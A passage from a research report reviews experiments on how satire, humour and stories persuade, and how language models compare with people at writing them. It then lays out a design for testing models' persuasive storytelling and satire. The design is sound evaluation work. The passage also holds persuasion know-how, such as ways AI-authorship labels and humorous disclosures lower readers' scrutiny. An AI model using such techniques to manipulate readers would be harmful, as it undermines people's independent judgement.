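The comparison with the Adidas group measures the persuasive effect, because that group read nothing about McDonald's. The comparison with the regular article mixes the effects of format and content, since the satirical article criticised McDonald's while the regular one reported its good news. Brugman and colleagues suggest that the regular article may have raised trust while the satire lowered it. They propose adding a serious article that makes the same criticism as the satire, to separate the effect of satire from the effect of criticism.

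The experiments also offer little evidence that satire persuades because people enjoy it. Americans enjoyed the satire more than the news articles, but people who enjoyed what they read distrusted McDonald's less. In both countries, people found the satire less meaningful and thought-provoking than the news, and this was associated with more distrust. These are correlations, and the researchers asked about distrust before enjoyment.

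Changing the country mattered much less than changing the control group. The main exception was that Dutch readers did not enjoy the satire more than the news. Skalicky, Brugman, Droog and colleagues (2021), in *Satire from a far-away land*, also found similar effects in Britain and New Zealand, where 652 people read a satirical or serious article about children's screen time. Readers of the satire discounted it far more than readers of the serious article did. They also recommended less screen time for pre-school children, but took a more positive view of screens' effects on children.

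That contradiction may come from the articles. The serious one warned that screens harm children's cognitive, social and physical development, and the questions covered the same three harms. The satirical one warned that children might become social-media influencers. Readers of the serious article may have been more negative because they had already read about the harms covered in the questions. As with McDonald's, the apparent effect of satire may come from differences in content.

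### Targets, policies and polarisation

Satire seems better at damaging opinions of a person or organisation than at changing views on policy. Burgers and Brugman's comparison suggests this, as does the earlier finding that late-night comedy made viewers rate candidates lower on the traits it mocked. The target in the McDonald's experiments was an organisation for this reason, but the results still showed no clear effect compared with the Adidas article.

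Satire may be more persuasive on some policy topics than on others. In *Political humor can be deeply persuasive*, McKelvey reports on a University of Missouri experiment that used clips from John Oliver's satirical news show. Students found Oliver more persuasive on payday lenders, an issue on which few had strong opinions, than on the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson. He was less persuasive when critical Facebook comments appeared below the video. The comments may have given viewers objections they had not thought of.

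Satire can also correct false beliefs. Boukes and Hameleers (2022) tested this in *Fighting lies with facts or humor*, using false information about crime rates and 849 participants. According to the National Communication Association, participants first read an accurate or false news article, then a regular fact-check, a satirical fact-check or a text with no correction. Both fact-checks were equally effective at reducing the false information's credibility and people's agreement with it. The regular fact-check worked particularly well among people who already agreed with it, while the satirical one worked regardless of prior agreement.

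The same experiment measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Neither kind of fact-check reduced it, and satire increased it under some conditions, as did agreeing with the fact-check. So a satirical text can make people's beliefs more accurate without improving their feelings about opponents, and may make those feelings worse.

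### What an average near zero can hide

Satire can persuade people even when the average format effect is zero. The two kinds of fact-check both worked, and they were equally effective. Droog and Burgers had no group that read nothing about the issue, so it's unclear whether their comic and plain texts both changed people's minds or neither did.

The average effect can also be zero because people moved in opposite directions. Suppose the satire about the council raises support for a ban by 6 points among people who already favour one, and lowers it by 6 among opponents, who think it mocks the complainers. If the two groups are the same size, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation grows from 25 points to about 30 because the two sides move apart. A study with a few hundred people per group could detect that. If people are equally likely to misread the satire whatever their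 earlier opinions, the standard deviation grows only to 25.7, and the study would probably miss the opposing shifts unless it asked readers whom the satire was mocking.

A precisely measured average effect near zero rules out a large average advantage for satire among the texts and people studied. If the jokes in Droog and Burgers' six experiments had made criticism 5 points more persuasive on average, the combined results would almost certainly have shown it.

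## How well models write stories and jokes that persuade

Far fewer experiments have tested entertaining writing by language models than by people, and most of the models tested are now old. Even so, stories by GPT-4 persuaded readers about as well as stories by people, and readers found jokes by GPT-3.5 funnier than most amateurs' jokes. But most of this research measured whether people were absorbed or amused, and very little measured whether they changed their minds.

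### GPT-4's stories against human ones

In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) ran three experiments comparing human stories from earlier social science studies and interventions with GPT-4's own versions of them. The two versions were often equally absorbing and persuasive, but readers argued less against GPT-4's. The similar persuasiveness is consistent with Hölbling and colleagues' finding of almost no average difference between models and people across persuasive messages of all kinds.

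Accounts of the study differ on how well GPT-4's stories absorbed readers. The published summary reports that GPT-4 often matched the human stories, while the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that GPT-4's stories were worse at drawing readers in. Both could be true if GPT-4 fell short in only some of the comparisons.

Readers counterargued less with GPT-4's stories than with human ones but were not persuaded more, which suggests that stories don't persuade only by suppressing objections. GPT-4's stories may have been weaker in other ways, for example by being less moving. Readers may also have been just as watchful but had less to object to. Chu and Liu count logical coherence among ChatGPT's strengths, and even a careful reader will find fewer faults in a coherent story.

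The human stories may also have been easy to match. The students Green and Brock tested found a story from earlier psychology experiments less absorbing than an excerpt from a bestseller, so a model that matches the stories researchers use may not match a good novelist.

### Less absorption and fewer pronouns

*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, GPT-3.5, on stories meant only to entertain. One hundred German students each had 50 minutes to write a story of up to 400 words about an assigned character, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote stories from the same 100 assignments. Then 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, with no hint that an AI might have written it, and rated the experience from 1 to 7.

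| Rating | Students' stories | GPT-3.5's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (e.g. thought-provoking) | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in transportation was statistically significant, and barely so (d = 0.21, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). Other comparisons have favoured AI. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

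The researchers attribute the lower absorption to fewer personal pronouns, which made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in GPT-3.5's. The gap was widest for "I", "me" and "my", which made up 2.8% of the students' words and 0.2% of GPT-3.5's. In the leaf-blower story, changing "Marta came off the night shift at seven" to "I came off the night shift at seven" puts the reader inside the character's head straight away.

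In the statistical model, pronouns account for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in transportation. But nobody varied the pronouns at random, and first-person stories differ from others in many ways. The students' stories were also about 90 words longer, and the estimate for length is too imprecise to rule it out as a cause. If pronouns are the cause, a user can easily fix the weakness by asking for a first-person story.

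The experiment did not measure attitudes, but other research allows a rough estimate of how much the lost absorption might reduce persuasion. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, one standard deviation more transportation (absorption in a story) was associated with only about 0.05 standard deviations more persuasion. A loss of 0.21 standard deviations in transportation would therefore reduce persuasion by about 0.01 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point on a 0–100 scale. The link between transportation and persuasion is uncertain, but it suggests that a model could write slightly less absorbing stories than people and persuade just as well.

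### Later experiments, and prose that is not a story

Research published in 2026 has mostly used models from 2024. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn residents' comments about redrawing school zones into first-person stories. In an experiment with 198 American parents, some read stories built around experiences, others read stories built around opinions, and others read a mixture. A control group read lightly edited comments by real residents.

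Parents respected the voices in the experience-based stories more than those in the opinion-based ones (3.72 against 3.29 on a five-point scale) and trusted them more (3.64 against 3.26). But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed their stance on rezoning. This is weak evidence that stories fail to persuade, because each parent read two stories in favour of rezoning and two against, so any effects could have cancelled out. With about 50 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

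Ratings of persuasiveness can mislead in the same way. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants rated half of the model's messages with personal stories as persuasive, the highest share for any strategy. But messages with questions about sources were the most likely to come just before a change of mind.

Another 2026 experiment used "narratives" to mean prose explanations rather than stories. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also read its explanation, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

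People followed the predictions more often when given an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral wording. Their judgements did not become more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

The result suggests that fluent prose can increase reliance without improving judgement. A tester who compares a story with a list of statistics could therefore mistake an effect of prose for an effect of storytelling.

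### Do models lack the techniques of fiction?

Some scholars doubt that models can write good enough fiction for any of this to matter much. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, describes an "AI-Fiction Paradox": developers train models on huge numbers of books, including novels, yet the models still struggle to write compelling long fiction. Elkins identifies three techniques that they find difficult:

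- **Narrative causation:** an event has to surprise readers when it happens but seem inevitable afterwards, as when Elizabeth Bennet realises in *Pride and Prejudice* that she has misjudged Darcy.
- **Revaluation:** a detail that seemed trivial has to become important later, such as a casual dinner guest who turns out to be the murderer.
- **Emotional architecture:** words, sentences, scenes and the whole plot have to build towards the same emotional moments.

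These techniques could matter for persuasion because a reader who feels that a story could only have ended one way has accepted its account of what causes what. In a persuasive story, that account is often the claim the reader is meant to believe.

Elkins cites studies suggesting that models tend to avoid conflict. Rettberg and Wigers examined 11,800 stories that one model wrote from one prompt and repeatedly found the same plot, in which someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. Tian and colleagues found that models' stories were uniformly positive and had less tension than human ones. Appel and colleagues found more positive emotion words in GPT-3.5's stories (5.5% of words) than in the students' (3.6%). A model with these tendencies might have Marta befriend the man with the leaf blower at a street party, which would give readers little reason to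 want a ban.

But most of Elkins's argument concerns novels. A model that writes from beginning to end may struggle to plant a clue in chapter two that becomes important in chapter thirty, but a 300-word story needs far less planning, and the model can redraft all of it. Elkins also mentions Anthropic research in which a model chose possible rhymes before starting a line of verse and then wrote towards them, so some planning does take place.

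Some of the evidence is also indirect because it tests how well models read stories rather than how well they write them. On one benchmark about whole novels, models judged 59.8% of claims correctly when a single sentence from the book was enough to decide, but 41.6% when they had to combine information from across the book.

Better instructions may also help. Elkins grants that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompt and how people work with it. When Tian and colleagues built explicit features such as turning points into the process, performance improved by more than 40%. In another study, expert prompts changed which conventions appeared but did not reliably make the plots seem more varied.

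A story can also persuade without being great literature. GPT-4's stories persuaded as well as human ones, although the University of Florida reports that they were less absorbing. The weaknesses Elkins describes are a reason to test a model's best stories as well as its default ones, but they don't show that its fiction is harmless. Elkins warns that a model that mastered these techniques could manipulate people on a large scale.

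### Jokes, from GPT-2 to *The Onion*

Models have improved quickly at writing jokes. Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, tested GPT-2, a 2019 model. Its jokes averaged 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, while jokes people posted on Reddit averaged 2.8.

Two years later, GPT-3.5 was funnier than most amateurs. In October 2023, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024, *How funny is ChatGPT?*) gave 105 American online workers nine comic tasks. They made up funny meanings for three acronyms, completed three fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "A lesser talked about room in the White House", and described three bad experiences, such as hearing a friend sing terribly. Another 200 people then rated a random selection of jokes by the workers and by GPT-3.5 without knowing who had written them.

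| Task | Share of human writers whom GPT-3.5 beat |
|---|---|
| Acronyms | 73% |
| Filling in blanks | 63% |
| Describing a bad experience | 87% |

GPT-3.5's jokes averaged 2.63 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.20 for the workers' jokes. Both averages were below the midpoint, so most of the jokes weren't very funny. The workers earned $2.58 for all nine jokes, so they had little incentive to polish them.

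Gorenz and Schwarz also compared GPT-3.5 with professional writers at *The Onion*. They showed the model 50 of the site's headlines about local life and asked for 20 more in the same style. 217 students each rated five headlines from each source. *AI outshines humans in humor* (Dolan, 2024) reports no significant difference in funniness. GPT-3.5 wrote the top-rated headline, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly."

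The sample was large enough that a clear advantage for the professionals would probably have shown up. But GPT-3.5 had 50 professional examples to imitate, and it only had to write one-line headlines. The winning headline also doesn't criticise anyone or argue for anything. Persuasive satire needs a target and a judgement, and a longer piece has to keep both clear while staying funny. The experiment did not test whether GPT-3.5 could do that.

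Funniness is also a poor measure of persuasiveness. Walter and colleagues found that funnier messages were more persuasive only up to a point.

### Humour in health stories

In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to add humour to stories with a practical message. Each story was about 350 words long and followed a narrator who struggles with a health habit and finds a small strategy that helps. Thirty-one people aged 61 to 82 each read four stories, two with humour and two without. One story in each pair was personalised using what the reader had said about their own habits and difficulties. The researchers presented all the stories as online posts by older people.

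The humour was gentle and self-mocking. Separate raters found the humorous versions about 2 points funnier on a 0 to 10 scale, so the model had followed the instruction. The older readers then rated each story from 1 to 7 on empathy, understanding, relatability, relevance and authenticity. Personalisation raised relevance by 0.58 points and relatability by 0.40. Humour had no detectable benefit, and its estimated effects on all five ratings were slightly negative, between −0.10 and −0.19.

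The ratings were too close to the top of the scale to show much improvement from humour. On every question, more than half the answers were 7 out of 7. Personalised stories without humour averaged 6.65 for empathy, so humour could have raised that average by at most 0.35, but could have lowered it by far more. In the personalised stories, the averages with humour were 0.26 to 0.39 points lower than those without. In the other stories, which had a little more room at the top, they were between 0 and 0.20 points higher. The study was too small to show whether humour really affected the two kinds of story differently, but having so little room at the top of the scale could produce this pattern.

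With 31 people, the researchers could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Most of the readers were highly educated women, and all of them said they liked humour, so the study provides little evidence about people who don't. The humorous and serious versions of the non-personalised stories also had different narrators, Mary and Jack.

More importantly for persuasion, Quan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's attitude or intention towards a health habit changed. A reader might feel no closer to a funny narrator but still decide to take up walking. One participant enjoyed the humour in the first story but later tired of the style and called the stories "formulaic", which suggests a problem for studies in which people read several pieces by the same model.

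### What the AI label does

Readers also react to who they think wrote a piece. When Chu and Liu labelled a story as AI-written, readers were less absorbed and counterargued more, whether or not AI had written it. The label had this effect even though GPT-4's writing itself reduced counterarguing.

These two effects can cancel each other out. Suppose readers raise three objections to a human story and two to an unlabelled story by a model. If the label adds one objection, readers will raise three to the labelled story too. A tester who compared only the human story and the labelled one would wrongly conclude that the model's writing had no effect on counterarguing.

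Labeling a story as AI-written may reduce readers' absorption (transportation) more than the AI's writing does. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Messingschlager and Appel in which an AI label lowered transportation by about 0.45 standard deviations, roughly twice the difference between GPT-3.5's stories and the students'. The label had less effect for science fiction, perhaps because an AI author seems less out of place there.

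Some readers suspect an AI even when a story isn't labeled. When Appel and colleagues asked readers whether a computer program had written their story, the average answer was slightly above the midpoint of the scale even for the students' stories. Readers who suspected an AI had also been less absorbed, although a dull story may make people suspicious. In the rezoning experiment by Overney and colleagues, 28% of the parents who read real residents' comments thought an AI had written them, compared with 48% of those who read the mixed stories, which did come from a model. Some parents were upset to learn that a model had written the stories about personal experiences, and a few felt cheated.

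An AI label seems to lower ratings less for jokes, at least when they are good. Bower and Steyvers found that people rated human-written jokes almost the same whether the label named a person (2.83) or an AI (2.77). In *Alleviating Aversion to Artificial Intelligence in Digital Advertising with Humorous Disclosures*, by Karpinska-Krakowiak, Hajduk and colleagues, 240 people rated two puns from an old joke-generating program on a seven-point scale. The better pun scored about 3.5 under either label. The weaker one scored 2.45 when people thought a professional copywriter had written it and 1.85 when they thought an AI had.

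An AI label might make people think less hard about a joke. *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain activity of 57 Mandarin speakers as they read puns. People had written all the puns, but one group believed that an AI chatbot was sending them. Both groups found the puns about equally funny, but the chatbot group showed a weaker brain response linked to the effort of making sense of a punchline, and a stronger later response linked to amusement.

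Rao and colleagues suggest that people expect less of an AI, so they work less hard to understand its jokes and are more pleasantly surprised by them. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. If the same thing happened with jokes that make a claim, an AI label could make people scrutinize jokes less, even though it makes them argue more against stories. We can't learn this from the experiment, because a pun about the shape of a turtle's heart contains no claim to check.

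A joke in the label itself can also soften its effect. In another experiment by Karpinska-Krakowiak and colleagues, 586 people saw a burger advertisement with a note about whether an AI had made it. The researchers wrote serious and humorous versions of the note, including one that blamed any faults in the AI's work on the office cat walking across the keyboard. People rated how likely they were to buy on a scale from 1 to 7.

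| Note about authorship | Made by AI | Made without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2.92 | 4.42 | 1.50 |
| Less funny joke | 3.25 | 3.87 | 0.62 |
| Funnier joke | 3.85 | 4.70 | 0.85 |

The funnier joke reduced the disadvantage of AI authorship by almost half. The less funny joke seems to have reduced it further, but mainly because it made people less willing to buy when the advertisement was made without AI. Neither joke made the AI-made advertisement as appealing as one with a serious note saying no AI was involved. Deciding to buy a burger is also very different from changing one's mind about a policy. Still, if readers take a funny admission of AI authorship less seriously than a plain one, it may make them less wary.

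### What nobody seems to have tested

The experiments leave large gaps when it comes to attitudes:

| Piece by a model | Compared with | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Human story | About equal for GPT-4 (Chu and Liu) |
| Experience-based stories on both sides of an issue | Opinion-based stories on both sides | No clear difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Overney and colleagues) |
| Self-contained story | Plain argument with the same claims | No known test |
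| Joke or comic piece | Plain argument, human joke or unrelated text | No known test |
| Satire | Plain argument, human satire or unrelated text | No known test |
| Story, joke or satire with strong reasons | The same format with weak reasons | No known test |

Some of these tests may exist in little-noticed journals or company reports. The closest substitute for a test comparing stories with arguments is the storytelling prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, which was no more persuasive than the basic prompt. There also seems to be no published experiment on whether stories, jokes or satire by the leading models of 2026 change attitudes.

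Combining existing results on humour doesn't show how persuasive a model's jokes would be. Human-written humour has a small average effect on attitudes, and GPT-3.5 could already write jokes that people found funny, but those jokes only had to be funny. To persuade someone to support a ban on leaf blowers, a model has to write a joke that makes people laugh, contains a reason for the ban and doesn't make the noise seem too trivial to legislate about.

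## Building the conditions and the test messages

To find out whether a model persuades better through stories, jokes or satire than through plain argument, a tester has to decide what each group reads, who writes it, and how to check that the stories work as stories and the jokes are funny.

For example, a model might make the case that a city should charge drivers £6 to enter its centre. It writes this case as an argument, a story, a humorous piece and a satire, each about 300 words long. The facts below about the charge are invented, but a real test should use true ones because participants may remember them.

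### What each group reads

The tester randomly assigns people to seven groups, and each person reads one text. The last column shows each group's average support for the charge after reading, on the 0–100 scale. These numbers are invented.

| Text | Extract | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | "Traffic would fall by a fifth, buses would cross the centre eight minutes faster, and the fees would pay for night buses." | 52 |
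| Story | "Dina's shift had started eight minutes ago. Between her bus and the hospital stood forty cars, nearly all with one person inside." | 50 |
| Humorous piece | "Traffic in our city centre is so slow that I got a parking ticket while driving." | 50 |
| Satire | "Motorists' Group Warns £6 Charge Could Destroy Historic Traffic Jam" | 49 |
| Unrelated story | "When the piano tuner lifted the lid, he found a letter addressed to his mother." | 45 |
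| Unrelated comic piece | "I put the wardrobe together in twenty minutes, and the fire brigade had me out of it within the hour." | 47 |
| Unrelated article | "Most pianos need tuning twice a year." | 45 |

The last three texts are *active controls*, comparison messages of the same kind and length that do not argue for the tested claim. They serve the same purpose as the neutral-topic chats in the conversation experiments.

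Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Story − unrelated story | +5 | The effect of what the story conveys about the charge, apart from the effect of reading any story |
| Humorous piece − unrelated comic piece | +3 | The effect of what the piece conveys about the charge, apart from being amused |
| Unrelated comic piece − unrelated article | +2 | The effect of being amused on answers about something else |
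| Story − argument | −2 | The format effect, if both texts make the same claims |
| Satire − humorous piece | −1 | The effect of leaving readers to infer the claim, if both pieces make the same criticism |

Support was 50 after both the story and the humorous piece, but the story had the larger persuasive effect. The joke about the wardrobe also raised support for the charge by 2 points, perhaps because amused people are more agreeable. A tester whose only control group read the article would have attributed those 2 points to the argument for the charge.

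A tester can calculate the format effect of humour in two ways. Comparing the humorous piece directly with the argument gives 50 − 52 = −2. Comparing each with its own control first gives (50 − 47) − (52 − 45) = −4. A campaigner can use the direct figure to see which text leaves readers more supportive. The second figure removes the effect of the good mood that any comic piece would create, so it comes closer to measuring how well the jokes make the case. However, its margin of error is about 40% wider because it combines four averages instead of two. The direct comparison is the better main result, and the tester should name it as such before seeing the data.

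The controls must be unrelated to the topic. A story about a woman who misses her train could remind people how much they hate waiting in traffic. A neutral news report about the charge would be worse, because it could itself change opinions, as the regular article about McDonald's may have done. To measure scrutiny too, the tester needs two versions of each of the four messages, one with strong reasons and one with weak reasons, which raises the number of groups from seven to eleven.

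### Matched writing and free writing

To isolate the effect of format, the tester has to make sure the argument and the story make the same claims at about the same length. The tester lists the claims, such as the fall in traffic, the faster buses and the night buses, and tells the model to include all of them in every text. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test then lists the claims in each text, and the tester rejects any text with a missing or extra claim.

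Having to include statistics can ruin a story. A model that has to fit three of them into 300 words of fiction may write something like this: "'Did you know,' said the bus driver, 'that a £6 charge would cut traffic by a fifth?'" If that story persuades nobody, the experiment has shown only that a story written like a leaflet does not work. Satire is even harder to match with the other messages because readers have to infer its claims. The tester therefore has to ask some readers what they took those claims to be.

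Matching is easier when the joke is short, like the closing remarks in Droog and Burgers' transcripts. In one student debt experiment, readers still rated the two comic versions funnier (5.4 and 4.5 out of 7) than the plain version from the same comedian (2.3). But a closing one-liner can't show how persuasive a model could be with a whole comic piece.

The alternative is free writing, in which the model gets the same goal and word limit for every format but chooses its own claims. This shows what someone who asked a model for a persuasive story would get. But it confounds format with information density, since a freely written argument may contain fifteen facts and a freely written story two.

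Reporting both kinds of comparison is more informative than choosing one. These are three invented patterns of persuasive effects:

| Matched argument | Matched story | Free argument | Free story | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 11 | 7 | The story format costs little, but a free argument gains from its extra facts |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 8 | Matching damaged the story, or the free story found better reasons |
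| 7 | 10 | 9 | 12 | Stories have an advantage that does not depend on who chose the claims |

A researcher who wants to know why stories persuade needs the matched result, which supports conclusions about storytelling, such as "the same claims persuade less as a story". A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs the free result, because users will not give the model a list of claims to match. That result supports conclusions about the model, such as "this model's stories persuade as well as its arguments".

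When the two disagree, as in the second row, the tester can ask readers what the free story claims and have the model write a plain argument from their answers. This matches the argument to the story without changing the story. If the new argument also persuades by 8 points, the free story's success probably came from its reasons. If it persuades by only 3, that success probably came from the storytelling. The new argument may be thin, though, so it should not replace the best argument the model can write.

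### Getting the model's best work

A single prompt shows what a model does by default. To conclude that a model cannot write persuasive satire, evaluators need evidence that someone tried hard to get it to do so. This process is called *elicitation*.

The first step is to vary the instructions. One prompt might ask for a first-person story, since the lack of "I" may have made GPT-3.5's stories less absorbing. Another might ask the model to plan before writing, or name the satire's target and the judgement readers should reach.

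Better instructions may not be enough. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) had models continue stand-up routines and suspense stories. Comedians alternate between setting up a joke and delivering it, but a model without guidance tended to put a punchline in nearly every passage. Explicit instructions, an example to imitate and extra thinking time did not reliably fix the rhythm. A second model, trained on human routines and stories, helped by predicting how funny or suspenseful the next passage should be. The writing model produced six versions of each passage, and the software kept the one closest to the prediction. For the suspense stories, choosing from more versions brought the result closer to the prediction.

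The tester can also choose among whole drafts. For example, the model might write 30 drafts in each format, and a quick screening might cut them to ten. A *pretest panel*, a group of people who will not take part in the main experiment, would then pick the best.

The simplest method is to ask the panel how persuasive each draft is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness*, a 2007 article in the *Journal of Communication*, defends such ratings as useful when people develop messages, while warning that they may be biased. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) objects that the usual evidence for them, a correlation between people's ratings and how far they are persuaded, cannot show that the ratings put messages in the right order. An invented example with two kinds of reader shows why:

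| Reader | Story: rating | Story: attitude change | Argument: rating | Argument: attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 7 | +8 | 6 | +10 |
| Resistant | 3 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

For each text, the reader who gives the higher rating also changes more, so ratings and persuasion correlate perfectly within each text. Yet both readers rate the story higher than the argument and change more after the argument. Ratings seem especially likely to mislead in this way when texts are entertaining, because people may rate a text highly for being enjoyable. The highly rated personal stories in *Beyond One-Way Influence* may be an example, although that analysis covered only 73 people.

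A better panel assigns each person one draft at random and measures their attitudes before and after reading it. It probably doesn't need to measure behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation, and reports that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. However, effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated in the petition experiments with AI described earlier, which is a reason not to rely completely on this finding.

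The draft that scores best with a panel may also win partly by luck. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and 50 people read each draft, the average for a draft has a standard error of about 2 points. Among ten equally good drafts, the top scorer will then appear about 3 points better than the average draft by chance. The persuasive effect therefore has to be estimated from new participants who read the winning drafts, not from the panel's results.

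Every format needs the same number of prompts, drafts and panel members. Otherwise the tester may compare the best of 30 stories with the first argument the model wrote. Testing some unselected drafts is also useful, since most users will not have a panel to choose the best one. The main test needs several texts per format, because one brilliant joke is weak evidence of how well jokes persuade in general.

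### Human writers

The human baseline should include messages about the congestion charge written by at least amateurs and professionals. Comparing the model with amateurs shows whether it gives ordinary people an ability they lack, and comparing it with professionals shows whether it can replace or outdo the people campaigns already hire.

Building a serious baseline takes a lot of work. To find skilled members of the public for their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and 9,475 conversations, then invited about the top tenth back. The 87 who returned were 2.5 percentage points more persuasive than random members of the public. They earned £24 an hour, while the professional canvassers earned £140 and were no more persuasive. Testers should therefore select people by how their work affects readers, since a high fee doesn't guarantee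 a strong baseline.

Writers could be chosen through a competition. A hundred amateurs would each write a story about the charge for a panel to read, and the ten whose stories changed attitudes most would write again for the main test. Each professional should be good at the format they are assigned: a short-story writer for the story, a comedian for the humorous piece, a satirist for the satire, and a campaign copywriter for the argument. A satirist may never have tried to win support for a policy, so pairing one with a campaigner would strengthen the baseline.

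Human writers and models need the same goal, word limit and list of claims, if there is one. Their drafts also need to go through the same selection process. If a panel picks the best of 30 drafts from the model but a comedian submits only one piece, the result partly measures the panel's selection. One fair comparison uses first drafts from both. Another lets both revise after the panel has read their work, and reports the hours and money each side used.

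The tester also has to make sure the human writers don't use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their chat software. That wouldn't suit a novelist who drafts over several days, but the tester could ask for the document's revision history or supervise the writing sessions.

### What readers know about the source

Readers' reactions depend on who they think wrote a text. In Droog and Burgers' experiments, readers discounted a plain text about Brexit more, and found it a little funnier, when it carried the comedian Trevor Noah's name instead of the newsreader Lester Holt's. They rated its humour 3.0 out of 7 under Noah's name and 2.2 under Holt's. For a text about student debt, the ratings were 2.3 and 1.5.

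A tester who labels the satire "from a comedy website" and the argument "from a transport charity" is testing the labels as well as the writing. In the main test, it is simplest to name no author for any of the texts and tell participants afterwards who wrote them. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise did not tell people whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

A second, smaller experiment can then put each of three labels ("written by a person", "written by an AI" and "paid for by a campaign for the charge") on each of the four texts, making twelve groups. Every combination is worth testing because a label's effect may differ between formats. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI labels did not make persuasive messages less effective, but in the experiments on stories, such labels made readers less absorbed and more critical.

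The name of the format also acts as a label that sets readers' expectations. Miczo and Zhao point out that viewers of a sitcom with its jokes removed still expect a sitcom, and may react to the missing jokes. Similarly, a plain argument under the heading "Humour" might disappoint people. A neutral instruction such as "Please read this text" avoids the problem. But in real life readers usually know that they have opened a comic piece, and that knowledge may be what relaxes them or makes them discount the message. A tester can measure the heading's effect by showing some readers the neutral instruction and others a heading that suits each text.

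### Choosing the issues

The congestion charge has some advantages as a test issue. Many people have an opinion about it but few have built their identity around it, there are reasons on both sides, and traffic is easy to joke about. But if the tester chooses issues because they are funny, the results will overstate what humour can do on issues such as pensions or water pricing. The tester should therefore fix the list of issues before anyone writes the jokes.

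The issues also need to leave room for opinions to change. In Droog and Burgers' first climate experiment, participants rated climate change as a problem at 81 out of 100 on average after reading. A joke could have raised that average by at most 19 more points, and many participants were already at the top of the scale. Student debt averaged 66, which left more room.

Results for one issue may not carry over to another. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the models' lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across ten issues. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began at the 25th percentile of support and 3.7 points among those who began at the 75th. A test on the congestion charge in a city of cyclists could therefore find a smaller effect than the same test among commuters who drive.

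The models' win over the debaters is more convincing because the debaters chose the issues. A tester who wants a strong human baseline for satire could likewise let the satirists choose the issues.

The tester should include texts on both sides of each issue, because humour can trivialise a problem. For instance, satire against the charge might make the queues seem like a harmless local custom.

### Single texts and interactive stories

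A single fixed text is the best place to start, because everyone in a group reads the same words and the tester can check them beforehand. But a model can also write a story that responds to its reader. The reader might play Dina and decide whether to stay on the bus or walk, while the model writes what happens next. A test limited to fixed texts could therefore understate how persuasive the model can be.

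Interaction makes the comparison harder because readers may see different content. One may hear about night buses while another spends ten minutes talking to the driver about football. The tester needs an interactive argument and an interactive story on another topic, as well as single-text versions. Suppose the interactive story persuades by 9 points and the single-text story by 5. If interaction also adds 4 points to the argument, the 4-point gain isn't specific to stories.

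To find out whether the reader's choices matter, the tester can give each finished interactive story to a second participant as ordinary text. Both people see the same words, but only the first has made any choices.

*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) offers a design for testing interactive humour. Its online experiment with a German-speaking chatbot had five groups: three with aggressive, friendly or self-defeating humour, one with a serious version, and a control group. Comparing the humorous chatbots with the serious one can show whether humour matters, and comparing them with each other can show whether the kind of humour matters. For the congestion charge, an aggressive bot might mock drivers and a self-defeating one might mock its own obsession with buses.

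Length is another difficulty in conversation. With single texts, the tester can discard drafts that are too long. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed a word limit only loosely during live chats, with some regularly writing too much and others too little. So each day they gave each model a new target:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length of the human messages, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the sample already collected. If people average 54 words and the model has averaged 60 in the first half of the study, the new target is (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words. The averages match by the end, although individual messages may still differ a lot in length.

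### Checking that a story is a story

Before the main test, a separate group should check that the texts are what the tester says they are (a *manipulation check*). If Dina's story reads like a leaflet, a format effect of zero is not evidence about the effect of stories.

Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, developed a way to measure how story-like a text is. They used posts and comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Seven students judged whether each of 620 texts contained a story. Smaller groups of them rated six features from 1 to 5:

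- **Agency:** how far clear, consistent characters drive the action.
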